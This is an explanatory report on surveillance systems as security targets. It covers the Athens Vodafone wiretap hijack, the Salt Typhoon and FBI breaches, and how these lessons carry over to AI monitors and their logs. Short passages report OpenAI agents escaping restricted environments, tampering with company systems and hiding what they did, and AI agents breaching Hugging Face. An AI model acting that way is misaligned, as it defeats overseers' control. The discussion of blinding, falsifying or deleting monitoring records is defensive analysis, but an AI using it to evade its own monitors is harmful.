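# Monitoring systems as security weaknesses, from wiretaps and cameras to AI oversight

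## What counts as monitoring infrastructure, and what does an attacker gain from it?

Iran installed tens of thousands of street cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. In February 2026, Israel used those cameras to help track down and kill Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, according to two anonymous sources cited in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026).

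Monitoring infrastructure is the sensors, records, software and staff access through which an authority or company watches people, networks or AI systems. Tehran's cameras are one example. Anyone who takes over such a system gains its sensitive records and its privileged access to whatever it watches. Security engineers have warned about this danger in telephone wiretaps since at least the 1990s, and it now arises for AI monitors too. An AI monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reviews what an AI system is asked, reasons, says or does, and flags or stops it. The question is whether AI monitoring, especially when one organisation runs it centrally, creates the same sort of target as a wiretap system or a camera network, and which designs would reduce the risk.

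### The parts of a monitoring system

Lawful intercept is the function in a phone or internet network that copies a target's communications to the authorities under a legal order. *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004), by three engineers at the network equipment maker Cisco, describes how the parts of a lawful intercept system fit together.

To start a wiretap, a law enforcement agency delivers a warrant or court order to the network operator. Authorised staff at the operator enter the target's identity, the type of tap and its duration into an administration system. The request goes to a server called the "mediation device", which instructs an access point to start copying the target's traffic. The access point is usually the router or switch where the target's line joins the network. It sends the copied traffic to the mediation device,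 which converts it to the format the country requires and delivers it to the agency. Metadata (records about a communication, such as who contacted whom and when, without its content) often travels separately, because some warrants cover only metadata. The agency can submit requests and receive results, but it has no access to the operator's tapping equipment. Each tap should also have a time limit, so that a fault cannot leave it running after the authorisation ends. Baker and colleagues expected the mediation device to be "a prime target for attacks".

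A camera network and an AI monitor have much the same parts.

| Part | Wiretap system | Camera network | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or tap | Router or switch that copies traffic | Camera | Software that captures prompts, reasoning, answers and actions |
| Transport | Links to the mediation device and on to the agency | City network or the internet | Connection between the AI system and the monitor |
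| Store | The agency's files, and the operator's list of taps | Video archive | Logs |
| Analysis | Investigators and their software | Face recognition and video search | A classifier or second AI model, then human reviewers |
| Management interface | Screen where staff enter a target | Control-room console | Settings for rules, alerts and access to logs |
| Power to act | Starting or ending a tap | Mostly indirect, through police | Blocking an account or stopping a process |

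The sensor of an AI monitor can capture more than a wiretap or a camera. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and answers alone. The logs may therefore also contain information that neither the user nor the model stated openly.

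Any account of what a monitor can do has to include the staff who read its alerts, because action on its analysis often depends on them. A cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, weeks before the company's AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. The company missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

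### Four things an attacker can gain

Most obviously, an attacker can read what the system collects. Kang and Mednick cite Israeli media reports that Hamas hacked surveillance cameras in southern Israel before its October 2023 attack and used them to watch army patrols.

An attacker can also learn who is being watched, which may be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than the recordings. In February 2026 the FBI found an intrusion into a system that stored metadata from its phone surveillance. The system held no call content, but the breach exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). John Fokker, a former Dutch police official, told the outlet that a foreign service can use such a list to learn which contacts to cut off, which agents to bring home and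 whether somebody has already found them out. A phone number does not always identify its owner, but a set of them can show who associates with whom. Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reported that the system also held personal details of people under investigation, and collecting less call content would not have protected these details or the phone numbers.

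Third, an attacker can blind the system or falsify what it shows. The computer scientist Matt Blaze and three colleagues found basic weaknesses in the equipment that police had used for decades to tap landlines. Blaze noted in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007) that such flaws can make it easier for criminals to evade legal surveillance. Falsification can be worse than a blackout because the people in charge keep trusting information that someone else has altered.

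Finally, an attacker can use the system's own power to act. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used Vodafone Greece's built-in wiretapping functions to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, without any court order, as Prevelakis and Spinellis recount in *The Athens Affair* (2007). The general reason is that the technical capability "cannot differentiate between good guys and bad guys", as the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote about a later breach in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor* (2024). If an AI monitor can suspend accounts or halt processes, an attacker who controls it can do the same to legitimate ones.

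These gains depend on different parts of the system, so a safeguard against one may do little against another. Encrypting an archive makes the recordings harder to read, but it does not stop someone with an administrator's password from starting a new tap or looking through the list of existing ones.

### Who the attacker might be

*Risking Communications Security* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2007) listed unauthorised users, trusted insiders and government agents as the three dangers of a new US law that allowed wiretaps without a warrant when one end of a communication appeared to be abroad. That list needs some additions, and unauthorised users and trusted insiders can be hard to tell apart. In the Greek case, investigators never established whether the intruders worked from outside or had help within the company.

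Insiders matter because they already have the access that an outsider has to steal. Some governments run their cameras on networks with no connection to the internet, but Kang and Mednick point out that a single disloyal employee can compromise these too.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers. According to Nextgov/FCW, the FBI said the access in its 2026 breach "was obtained through a third party". Even an organisation that guards its own network well depends on the security of every company that connects to it or writes software for it.

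A legal order can compel the holder to hand over the records without any break-in. Whether that is a danger depends on who issues the order, and a company that operates in many countries may receive orders from many governments. In *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), fifteen computer scientists and security experts examined proposals to guarantee police access to encrypted data. The paper raises the question of whether a British developer whose messaging app has users in China must also give access to the Chinese police. It also warns of mistaken and fraudulent disclosures to people with no right to the data. Better intrusion detection does not help against these risks, but the holder can reduce them by not keeping the records or by keeping them in a form it cannot read.

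With AI monitors, the monitored system is another possible attacker. Wiretap designers have always had to consider the person under surveillance. Baker and colleagues assumed a sophisticated target, a customer at the far end of a line, who might detect the tap by tracing the route of the traffic or noticing a drop in service quality. An AI agent, however, may run on the same company's computers as the software that watches it, so that software also needs protection from the agent. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents escaped restricted environments, tampered with company systems and in some cases tried to conceal what they had done, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026).

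### Three separate claims about the risk

People who call monitoring a security weakness may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The first claim is that monitoring gives attackers another way into a system. In its 2000 policy on wiretapping, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, argued that a wiretapping requirement makes a protocol considerably more complex. It said this complexity tends to weaken security even when nobody is using the tap. Abelson and colleagues added that such features are hard to test properly because they are normally used in secret.

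The Greek case partly supports this claim. Vodafone Greece had not bought the lawful intercept option for its telephone switches, but in early 2003 a routine upgrade from the manufacturer, Ericsson, installed the interception code anyway. The upgrade did not include the management software, which would have kept a list of authorised taps to check against. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain that the intruders later used that code. It gave them a ready-made way to intercept conversations, but nobody has shown that it also let them into the switches in the first place.

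The second claim is that monitoring gives intruders more to steal once they get in by an existing route. *China tapped Google server secrets* (The Japan Times, 2013) reports that Chinese hackers who broke into Google's servers reached a database with years of information about US surveillance targets, including court orders. The current and former officials it cites did not suggest that the database had let the hackers in. It seems to have been their target, although it remained unclear how much they learned. Similarly, a log of employees' conversations with an AI model may open no new route into a company, but it could give an intruder with an ordinary stolen password more to take.

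The third claim is that centralising monitoring increases the damage from a single breach. Abelson and colleagues pointed to the US Office of Personnel Management, which held sensitive data for many federal agencies. When attackers got into its systems, all of those agencies lost data. The group feared the same result if one set of keys unlocked everybody's communications. Engineers would normally keep such keys offline or split them among several holders, but both precautions are impractical because police want access quickly. Breaches may still be less frequent under a centralised system, since one well-funded operator may suffer fewer than a hundred careless ones.

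These claims call for different remedies. If the problem is an extra way in, the operator can leave the function out or simplify it. If the problem is the value of the records, the operator can keep fewer of them or delete them sooner. Splitting the system up reduces the size of the loss. These remedies also have drawbacks. Deleting records sooner, for example, may remove the only means of catching an attacker. Vodafone Greece kept its switches' transaction logs for only five days, and Prevelakis and Spinellis count those logs among the evidence that might have helped investigators trace the intruders.

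### Three kinds of centralisation

"Centralised" can also describe several different arrangements. Each can create a single point of compromise, where an attacker who takes over one system, credential or supplier can access or control everything that depends on it.

When records are kept in one store, as they were at the Office of Personnel Management, the danger is theft. One successful intrusion can take everyone's data.

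Centralised control means that one interface or account directs many sensors. In the wiretap design of Baker and colleagues, staff typically use a single interface to the mediation device, which then sets up the other components. The interface need not hold much data, but an attacker who took it over could, in principle, start or stop taps across the network. Baker and colleagues therefore wanted strict limits on who could use it.

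Shared software is easier to miss because the systems that run it may not be connected to each other. Hikvision and Dahua have sold cameras to many separate owners, who share no archive or control room but whose cameras have the same flaws. Check Point Research, a threat-intelligence group, traced a campaign against such cameras in early 2026 and judged it consistent with an Iranian practice of using hacked cameras to support missile operations. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that some of the flaws involved had been public, with a fix available, since 2017. The attacker has to break into each camera separately but does not have to find a new flaw each time. Installing the update would have helped these owners, while splitting up the records would not.

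A system can be centralised in one of these ways and dispersed in the others. For instance, a company might store its AI logs separately in each department but let one administrator's account change the rules for every monitor. An intruder would then have to break into every department's store to steal all the logs, but would need only that one account to switch off the monitoring.

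## How was the wiretap function of a Greek phone network hijacked?

The illegal taps at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, ran from August 2004 to March 2005. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military officers, peace activists and journalists. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* puts the total at 106 users.

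Two computer scientists, Prevelakis and Spinellis, wrote the fullest technical account after going through hundreds of pages of parliamentary testimony and technical documents and interviewing people close to the case. Nobody has found any recordings or knows how many of the calls the intruders listened to.

### The taps and their discovery

The intruders planted their own software in four of Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect one phone line to another. When a targeted phone made or received a call, the switch connected the call as usual and sent a copy to one of fourteen prepaid mobile phones, known as "shadow phones". The shadow phones also received automatic text messages with the caller's location and other details.

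Somebody opened the first shadow accounts in early June 2004. The software was installed on three switches between 4 and 10 August, just before the Athens Olympics opened on 13 August. It was installed on a fourth in late October, but the intruders never used that one for monitoring.

The hijackers gave themselves away on 24 January 2005, when they updated their software and this stopped some text messages from getting through. The switch automatically produced a failure report. Vodafone thought the fault was unusual but fairly harmless, and asked the switch's Swedish manufacturer, Ericsson, to look into it.

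Ericsson's investigators examined the snapshots that the switches regularly made of all their programs and data. They found the tapped numbers there, and then the rogue software, which was equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code. Older snapshots showed how long the taps had been running, and who had called whom, when and for how long.

Ericsson warned Vodafone on 4 March. Vodafone's technicians isolated the code on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, George Koronias, ordered them to remove it. On 9 March the family of Costas Tsalikidis, the engineer in charge of planning Vodafone's network, found him hanged in his flat. Koronias informed the prime minister's office on 10 March, but the public heard nothing until February 2006.

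### A tapping function with no list of requests

Ericsson's wiretap system had two parts. The tapping function inside the switch copied the calls, and the operator's staff would enter each court order in a separate management system. The management system listed the taps that staff had requested, and the switch listed the taps that were running. An auditor could compare the two lists to find any tap with no matching request, which somebody had probably set up without authority.

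Vodafone had only the tapping function, which came with the 2003 upgrade and was mentioned in Ericsson's accompanying letter. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) explains that Vodafone had not paid for the management system or the digital key that activated the function, because Greece had no law in place for such taps. The switches had contained a tapping function with no lawful use for about two years when a decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005. Koronias had ordered the rogue code removed two days earlier.

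There was therefore no list of authorised requests to compare with the active taps. Any active tap was unauthorised, so an audit should in principle have been easy. But the intruders had also hidden their activity from the switch's own reporting, and technicians doing routine maintenance saw nothing wrong.

The lack of a management system removed one obstacle for the intruders, but buying one probably would not have been enough to stop them. Comparing two lists of taps only works if both are accurate, and a switch under an intruder's control cannot be trusted to report its own taps. According to The Intercept, Koronias told investigators that the rogue software worked whether or not the lawful interception system was active.

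### How the evidence disappeared

Vodafone deleted the switches' transaction logs after five days because they shared disk space with billing data, which the company considered more important. By the time Ericsson found the code, any record of its installation the previous August had long since been deleted.

More evidence disappeared in July 2005, during the investigation, when Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that gave access to the switches' management system. The upgrade wiped the access logs and, against company policy, nobody had kept backups.

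Vodafone also destroyed the visitor books for the period of the faulty January update, because their six-month retention period had run out. According to a state report, the last person to access the switch before the text messages failed carried a visitor's badge.

One of the compromised switches was on the campus of Intracom Telecom, a Greek company that had written much of Ericsson's switch software under contract. Visitors to the switch had to sign in with both Intracom and Vodafone. Investigators did not have Vodafone's sign-in books, and Intracom's would not show visits by its own employees. These facts drew suspicion to Intracom but did not prove that it was involved.

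Saving the transaction logs would have required a longer retention period. But Vodafone still had the access logs and visitor books when it learned of the crime, so an instruction to stop destroying records would have saved them.

Removing the code did further damage. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that it almost certainly alerted the intruders, who could then switch off the shadow phones before anyone located them. Koronias said the company "had to react immediately". The head of Greece's intelligence service told investigators that the decision had limited what his agency could do.

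The timing is less clear than this suggests. According to the timeline published with the same article, the shadow phones made no further calls from 4 March, the day of Ericsson's warning and three days before Vodafone isolated the code. That may refer only to outgoing calls, or somebody may have tipped off the intruders earlier, in which case leaving the code in place might not have caught them.

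The police made mistakes too. They could have seized the equipment but seem to have held back for fear of disrupting the phone network. Instead they interviewed employees and relied on what Vodafone chose to give them.

In December 2006 Greece's communications privacy authority, ADAE, fined Vodafone €76 million. The company called the penalty "illegal, unfair and totally groundless" and planned to contest it before the Council of State, according to EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine*. The telecoms regulator fined it another €19.1 million in October 2007 (Belic, 2007, *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*). The Greek research centre KEDISA writes that the first fine was later "converted" to €50 million. This may confuse euros with pounds, since €76 million was then worth about £50 million.

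### Lessons for operators

Prevelakis and Spinellis wanted operators to have a plan for keeping all data, isolating the affected part of the network and working with the police after an intrusion. Vodafone had gone to the prime minister's office instead of the police or ADAE.

They also wanted operators to make better use of the information they already had. Phone companies analyse call records to spot customer trends, and a similar analysis might have revealed that calls to the shadow phones coincided with calls on the tapped ones. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin observed in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) that the logs in question were not necessarily meant for security. Indeed, a report about undelivered text messages exposed the taps.

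Prevelakis and Spinellis's most important technical proposal was a separate monitoring computer running its own software, so that an intruder who controlled a switch would not automatically control the evidence about it. Ericsson had solved the case by examining the snapshots away from the switches, but the switches had produced those snapshots themselves, and rogue software might alter such records before anyone saw them.

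These proposals have drawbacks. A separate monitoring computer is one more machine to protect. Another proposal, to merge call records with billing and accounting data from different parts of the company, might have helped Vodafone catch the intruders sooner. But anyone who broke into the merged records would have found a more complete picture of its customers' contacts.

They also warned that if the authorities scapegoat the operator whenever they cannot find the culprit, other operators will hide their incidents. They preferred an approach more like aviation safety, where national and international agencies closely supervise manufacturers and airlines.

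### What later investigations found

Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible. They thought help from inside Vodafone would have made the early stages much easier but found no conclusive evidence of it. In a 2006 report, ADAE had called the participation of insiders "absolutely necessary" in certain phases, according to the newspaper Neos Kosmos.

The authorities closed the wiretapping case in 2008 and reopened it two years later, according to The Press Project's *Tsalikidis doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder*. The new evidence came mainly from the shadow phones. In February 2015 an investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former employee of the US embassy in Athens. The investigator had concluded that the man bought four phones in the port of Piraeus in June 2004 and that three became shadow phones, according to Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy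 Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015).

The Intercept, which identified the man as a CIA officer, obtained a prosecutor's confidential report from June 2015. Investigators had found that a SIM card from one of the shadow phones had also been in a phone registered to the embassy. They traced more than 40 calls to and from the embassy involving that phone. In October 2016 another prosecutor proposed putting the man on trial for spying, according to Statewatch's *GREECE: Prosecutor wants US suspect to face trial for wiretapping*. No verdict has been reported.

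The phone records are good evidence of a link to the embassy, but not of who wrote the software or installed it in the switches. For that, The Intercept relied on unnamed sources and on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA).

A former senior US intelligence official told the outlet that the NSA had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to help protect the Olympics. The official said the agency had promised to remove them after the Games but secretly turned them back on. The leaked documents support parts of this account. According to one, NSA staff hacked Greek communications providers before the Olympics. Another is a 2012 presentation on exploiting foreign lawful intercept systems, so the agency was interested in targeting such systems. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment.

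If the official's account is right, the Greek government let an ally use its phone network for a limited purpose and then had no reliable way to check that the ally had stopped. In the wiretap system that Cisco engineers described in 2004, every tap was meant to expire with its authorisation, but in Athens no management system recorded an authorisation that could expire.

In the only international court ruling, *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Greece had not effectively investigated the engineer's death. The court summarised the wiretapping affair but noted that it could not tell from the material it had what the criminal investigation had concluded. Greek authorities have since deemed the death a murder, according to The Press Project. Neither decision establishes who ran the taps or whether Tsalikidis had any part in them.

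### Did the wiretap function cause the breach?

Ericsson's testimony is some of the best evidence that the wiretap function mattered. The Intercept reports that the company's managing director for Greece said the intruders' software had activated the function and "thus made illegal interceptions possible". Ericsson had supplied the function and had little to gain from saying this. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* reports that Blaze saw the case as evidence that intercept interfaces become inviting targets.

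Without the wiretap function, the intruders would have had to write their own code to copy a live call and send it to another phone without disturbing the original. They would have had to write it for specialised switches that few programmers knew, and get it working while those switches carried other people's calls. Adding more of their own code would also have increased the risk of a fault like the one that exposed them.

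However, the intruders had already done much of the difficult work by gaining access to the switches, changing software while it was running and hiding the changes for months. They might well have managed to write the copying function too, though nobody has published an estimate of how much longer that would have taken.

The calls were also exposed because Vodafone's network encrypted them over the radio link but not in the core of the network, where the switches are. Prevelakis and Spinellis note that end-to-end encryption makes legal wiretaps very difficult. An operator that must be able to tap calls therefore has a reason to leave them readable at the switch, which helps an intruder even if the switch has no tapping function.

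So the function probably made the eavesdropping cheaper and quicker, but it is unclear whether the eavesdropping would have been impossible without it.

In April 2025 Blaze told a US House committee that wiretap functions should be off by default and rigorously tested for security, according to testimony quoted by the blogger Alec Muffett. The Athens case suggests that turning them off may not be enough, because the intruders used Vodafone's wiretap function even though the company had never bought the key to activate it. Leaving the code out of the switches would have been safer.

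### Earlier warnings from the United States

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 US law, requires phone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. Landau (2024), in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*, explains that the wiretapping interface on the Greek switches followed a European standard modelled on the American requirements. Weaknesses in this kind of system could therefore affect phone networks well beyond Greece.

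According to Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity policy, the NSA found security problems in every CALEA-compliant switch it tested. Dickie George, a former technical director at the agency, told her this in 2011. Manufacturers had to submit their switches for testing if they wanted to sell them to the Defense Department.

This is a second-hand account of a conversation, published thirteen years later, though George was in a good position to know. It does not specify the number of switches, how severe the problems were, or whether they were in the wiretap function or elsewhere in the switch.

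That same year, Landau asked officials at the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces CALEA, whether their oversight included threat modelling, a standard way to work out how someone might attack a system, but they had never thought of it.

In 2010 the IBM researcher Tom Cross examined Cisco's published specifications for wiretapping internet traffic. Landau writes that Cross found several security problems, including one that let unauthorised people intercept communications. His findings are easier to check because the specifications were public.

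Chinese hackers who broke into Google had also reached its database of surveillance orders. Google disclosed the break-in in 2010, but news of their access to the database came only in 2013. Officials cited by The Japan Times believed the hackers wanted to find out which Chinese intelligence operatives in the United States were under surveillance.

Wiretap records were vulnerable even before CALEA. Landau recalls that the hacker Kevin Poulsen got into Pacific Bell's wiretap databases when phone companies still kept them at local work centres, a few in each city. She argues that CALEA led to more centralised storage of wiretap orders and that automation made a larger pool of them easier to reach, although she cautions that the technical details are not public.

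## What did the Salt Typhoon and FBI breaches reach?

In September 2024, news emerged that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into several large US phone and internet companies. Investigators concluded that the group had also got into the systems these companies use to carry out wiretap orders, according to Nextgov/FCW. In February 2026 the FBI, which requests wiretaps, noticed an intruder in one of its own surveillance systems.

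### What CALEA requires of carriers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules that put CALEA into practice, summarised the law in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). When the government presents a lawful order, a carrier must be able to intercept a particular subscriber's communications. It must also be able to provide "call-identifying information", meaning the origin, direction, destination and termination of each call, if it can reasonably obtain it. The carrier must deliver both to the government unobtrusively, and must protect communications that the order does not cover and information about the surveillance itself.

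CALEA does not let law enforcement agencies demand or forbid a specific design. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. The law originally covered phone companies, but in 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers that run their own facilities and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network.

Section 105 of the law requires carriers to ensure that interception and access to call-identifying information on their "switching premises" happen only with proper authorisation. After Salt Typhoon, the FCC, the carriers and several senators disagreed about whether this obliges a carrier to keep hackers out of its whole network.

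### What Salt Typhoon took

The FCC counted at least eight US communications companies among Salt Typhoon's victims. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) puts the number at nine or more and names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen.

Much larger figures also circulate, but they include other kinds of company. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) counts more than 200 US companies across 80 countries. ComplexDiscovery's *FBI Classifies Suspected Chinese Breach of Wiretap Surveillance System as ‘Major Incident’*, a commentary written with AI assistance, attributes a similar figure to the FBI official Brett Leatherman but does not say that the companies were American. The second version is more plausible because the campaign spread over so many countries. The commentary also says that the FBI notified about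 600 organisations that the hackers had shown interest in their networks.

The fullest official account is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an August advisory from agencies in thirteen countries, including the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It describes operations since at least 2021 against telecoms, government, transport, hotel and military networks. The agencies link these operations to at least three Chinese companies that supply China's military and Ministry of State Security. China denies involvement. A spokesman for its Washington embassy called the Salt Typhoon allegations "unfounded speculation", according to ComplexDiscovery.

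The intruders sought subscriber details, customer records, metadata and the content of communications. The NSA, CISA and FBI say this material, combined with data from hotels and transport companies, could let Chinese intelligence follow its targets' communications and movements around the world. ComplexDiscovery says the intruders obtained call records from tens of millions of Americans.

In a letter to the FCC, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), a senator quotes US officials who said the campaign let the Chinese government "geolocate millions of individuals" and record phone calls. The officials were describing what the access made possible, not how many people were actually followed or recorded.

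The hackers were more selective about whose calls they went after. Nextgov/FCW reports that their access let them directly target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 presidential campaign.

Much less is known about the breach of the wiretap systems. Nextgov/FCW reports that the intruders reached them, but it is unclear how many carriers were affected, how long the intruders had access, or whether they copied the lists of people under surveillance. A carrier's system would normally show only the taps on its own customers, so an intruder would have needed access to several carriers' systems to learn who was being wiretapped across the country.

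### Did the intruders come in through the wiretap systems?

The news outlet Axios and two US digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), have said that the intruders got in through the wiretap systems. If they are right, the intruders used a feature that the law required carriers to install, and Salt Typhoon is strong evidence that monitoring gives attackers another way into a network.

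The official technical accounts point to ordinary network equipment instead. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the intruders had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that investigators had not seen them use any previously unknown flaw. The flaws listed in their advisory, one of them public since 2018, are in routers, firewalls and remote-access products at the edge of a company's network. None is in a wiretap system. From the first devices, the intruders moved on through trusted connections between networks. The FCC's order also attributes the break-ins to known flaws and avoidable weaknesses.

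A former US official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7, a protocol that phone networks use to exchange signals with each other, for some early reconnaissance. That official and a second one said the hackers did not use it to get into the US networks.

This evidence is incomplete, partly because the advisory covers activity that only "partially overlaps" with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. The agencies also call the intruders' first points of entry "a critical information gap" and ask victims for more details. The intruders could have entered one carrier through its wiretap system and the others through their routers.

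Still, the attackers most likely got in through ordinary equipment and reached the wiretap systems afterwards. In a January 2025 ruling, the FCC warned more generally that a weakness in an administrative system or at a supplier could eventually let an attacker reach the surveillance systems, even if the switches were well protected.

On this version, Salt Typhoon supports a different claim, that monitoring gives intruders more to steal once they are inside. How much more is unclear. Many routers have a function that copies the traffic passing through them, which network engineers use for maintenance. According to the advisory, the intruders used it to collect customers' data, so they may have been able to intercept some communications without touching a wiretap system. The Athens case left a similar doubt about whether the intruders there needed the wiretap function. However, to learn whom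 the US authorities were tapping, the Salt Typhoon intruders needed the wiretap systems or some other record of the orders.

The campaign also shows that splitting a system up gives limited protection. US carriers are separate companies with separate networks, but the intruders got into many of them through the same few flaws in widely used equipment. The agencies say the intruders often attacked large numbers of vulnerable devices at once.

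The intruders also exploited the carriers' own security monitoring. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they used tools already present in a network to watch for changes to its equipment, and broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed them. They also deleted logs or switched off logging. The agencies advise victims to work out the full extent of an intrusion before removing all of the intruder's access at once, because a partial response can alert the intruder to the investigation. Vodafone Greece faced the same problem when it removed the rogue code from its switches.

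In August 2026, a congressional inquiry found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States after regulators acted against them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. Internet traffic commonly crosses several companies' networks, so this does not prove that the carrier took part in the hacking or knew about it.

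### The breach of the FBI's surveillance system

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log information from a system on its network. It first told Congress on 4 March, according to Sakellariadis in *FBI declares suspected Chinese hack of U.S. surveillance system*.

*FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information*, an Associated Press report in The Indiana Lawyer, quotes this first notice. According to the notice, the system was unclassified and held personal details of people under FBI investigation, as well as "returns from legal process", including the results of pen register and trap-and-trace surveillance. A pen register records the numbers a phone line dials, and trap-and-trace surveillance records the numbers that call it.

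According to the first notice, the intruder used "sophisticated" techniques that involved using the infrastructure of a vendor, a commercial internet service provider, to get around the FBI's security controls. The FBI's later public statement did not name the provider.

On 23 March, senior Justice Department officials classed the breach as a "major incident" under a 2014 law on government computer security. According to Bloomberg, the term covers breaches likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or other US interests, as well as those that expose a large amount of personal information. The label alone does not show which of these criteria the officials applied.

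According to Bloomberg, the second notice to Congress, which reported this decision, did not name a culprit or specify which data the intruder might have obtained. The report that surveillance targets' phone numbers had leaked comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Nextgov/FCW. They may well be right, since they described what the Justice Department had told Congress, but the FBI's public statement does not mention phone numbers.

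Politico and The Wall Street Journal reported that officials suspected Chinese hackers of the FBI breach, but Nextgov/FCW said it had not independently confirmed a definite link to China. The FBI has not publicly blamed anyone.

Even the system's name comes from the press. The Record's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency network following February incident* reports that unnamed sources identified it to other news organisations as the Digital Collection System Network. Headlines described the breach as a hack of the wiretap system because this network is connected to the FBI's tools for wiretaps and pen registers. The first notice mentions pen register and trap-and-trace results but not recorded calls.

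ComplexDiscovery reports that the FBI considers the techniques consistent with Salt Typhoon's methods, but this does not appear in the FBI statements or the notices quoted by Bloomberg, Nextgov/FCW and the Associated Press. It also predicts that defence lawyers will challenge surveillance evidence from the system on the grounds that an intruder could have altered it. The prediction is reasonable, because courts expect prosecutors to show that electronic evidence is authentic, but the quoted notices do not mention any altered records. ComplexDiscovery dates the breach from 17 February, when the FBI's inquiry began, but the intruder could already have been in the system for some time.

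Little more seems to have come out about this breach since April. In November 2026, news outlets reported a suspected attack on another FBI system, a database that police forces across the country use to share information about warrants, fugitives and missing people (Greig, 2026, *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*). US officials told The New York Times that China-linked hackers were probably responsible, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). That attribution doesn't establish who broke into the separate surveillance network in February.

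### Why a list of targets matters without the calls

A list of targets can show a foreign service which of its agents the FBI has discovered. If a number is missing from the list, the FBI may not have noticed its owner. The bureau has other ways to watch people, so a missing number is not proof, but it could still help the service decide where to take risks.

The metadata may also reveal how an investigation is progressing. If the FBI starts recording one person's calls and then those of three people whom that person phones, anyone who reads the results can see which connections interest the investigators. The dates might even suggest what prompted the inquiry, which could endanger an informant.

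This damage is also hard to repair. An organisation can replace stolen passwords, but the FBI cannot erase a foreign service's knowledge of who was under surveillance. It may have to assume that some of its targets have changed their behaviour, or that every target in the system has, if it does not know which records the intruder read.

The FBI's system may also have held more information in one place than a carrier's, because an agency can gather results from many carriers, while a carrier knows only about the orders served on it. The FBI breach therefore gives some support to the claim that centralising monitoring increases the damage from a single intrusion. How much support depends on how many investigations were in the system and how many the intruder saw, and neither figure is public.

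### The dispute over carriers' security duties

Before Salt Typhoon became public, a June 2022 report commissioned by CISA had warned US officials that the country's phone networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and that attackers could readily compromise them from anywhere in the world. According to Gallagher, CISA kept the report from the public for four years and resisted pressure from Congress to release it.

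Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing the report earlier would have given Congress time to impose mandatory security standards and prevent the hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right. The hackers apparently did not get in through SS7, one of the weaknesses in the report, but mandatory standards might also have made carriers fix the flaws that the hackers used.

In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception, including by hackers. It reasoned that a carrier cannot ensure that only authorised interception takes place unless it prevents every other kind.

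In the ruling, the FCC said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures such as limiting staff access by role, replacing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It said failing to fix known flaws would also appear to breach the duty. At the same time, the FCC proposed rules that would have required a much wider range of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to draw up plans to manage their cybersecurity risks.

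The Record reported that officials in the outgoing administration had argued that such minimum practices would have made the campaign "far riskier, harder and costlier for the Chinese". Three trade associations for phone, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and EPIC opposed the request.

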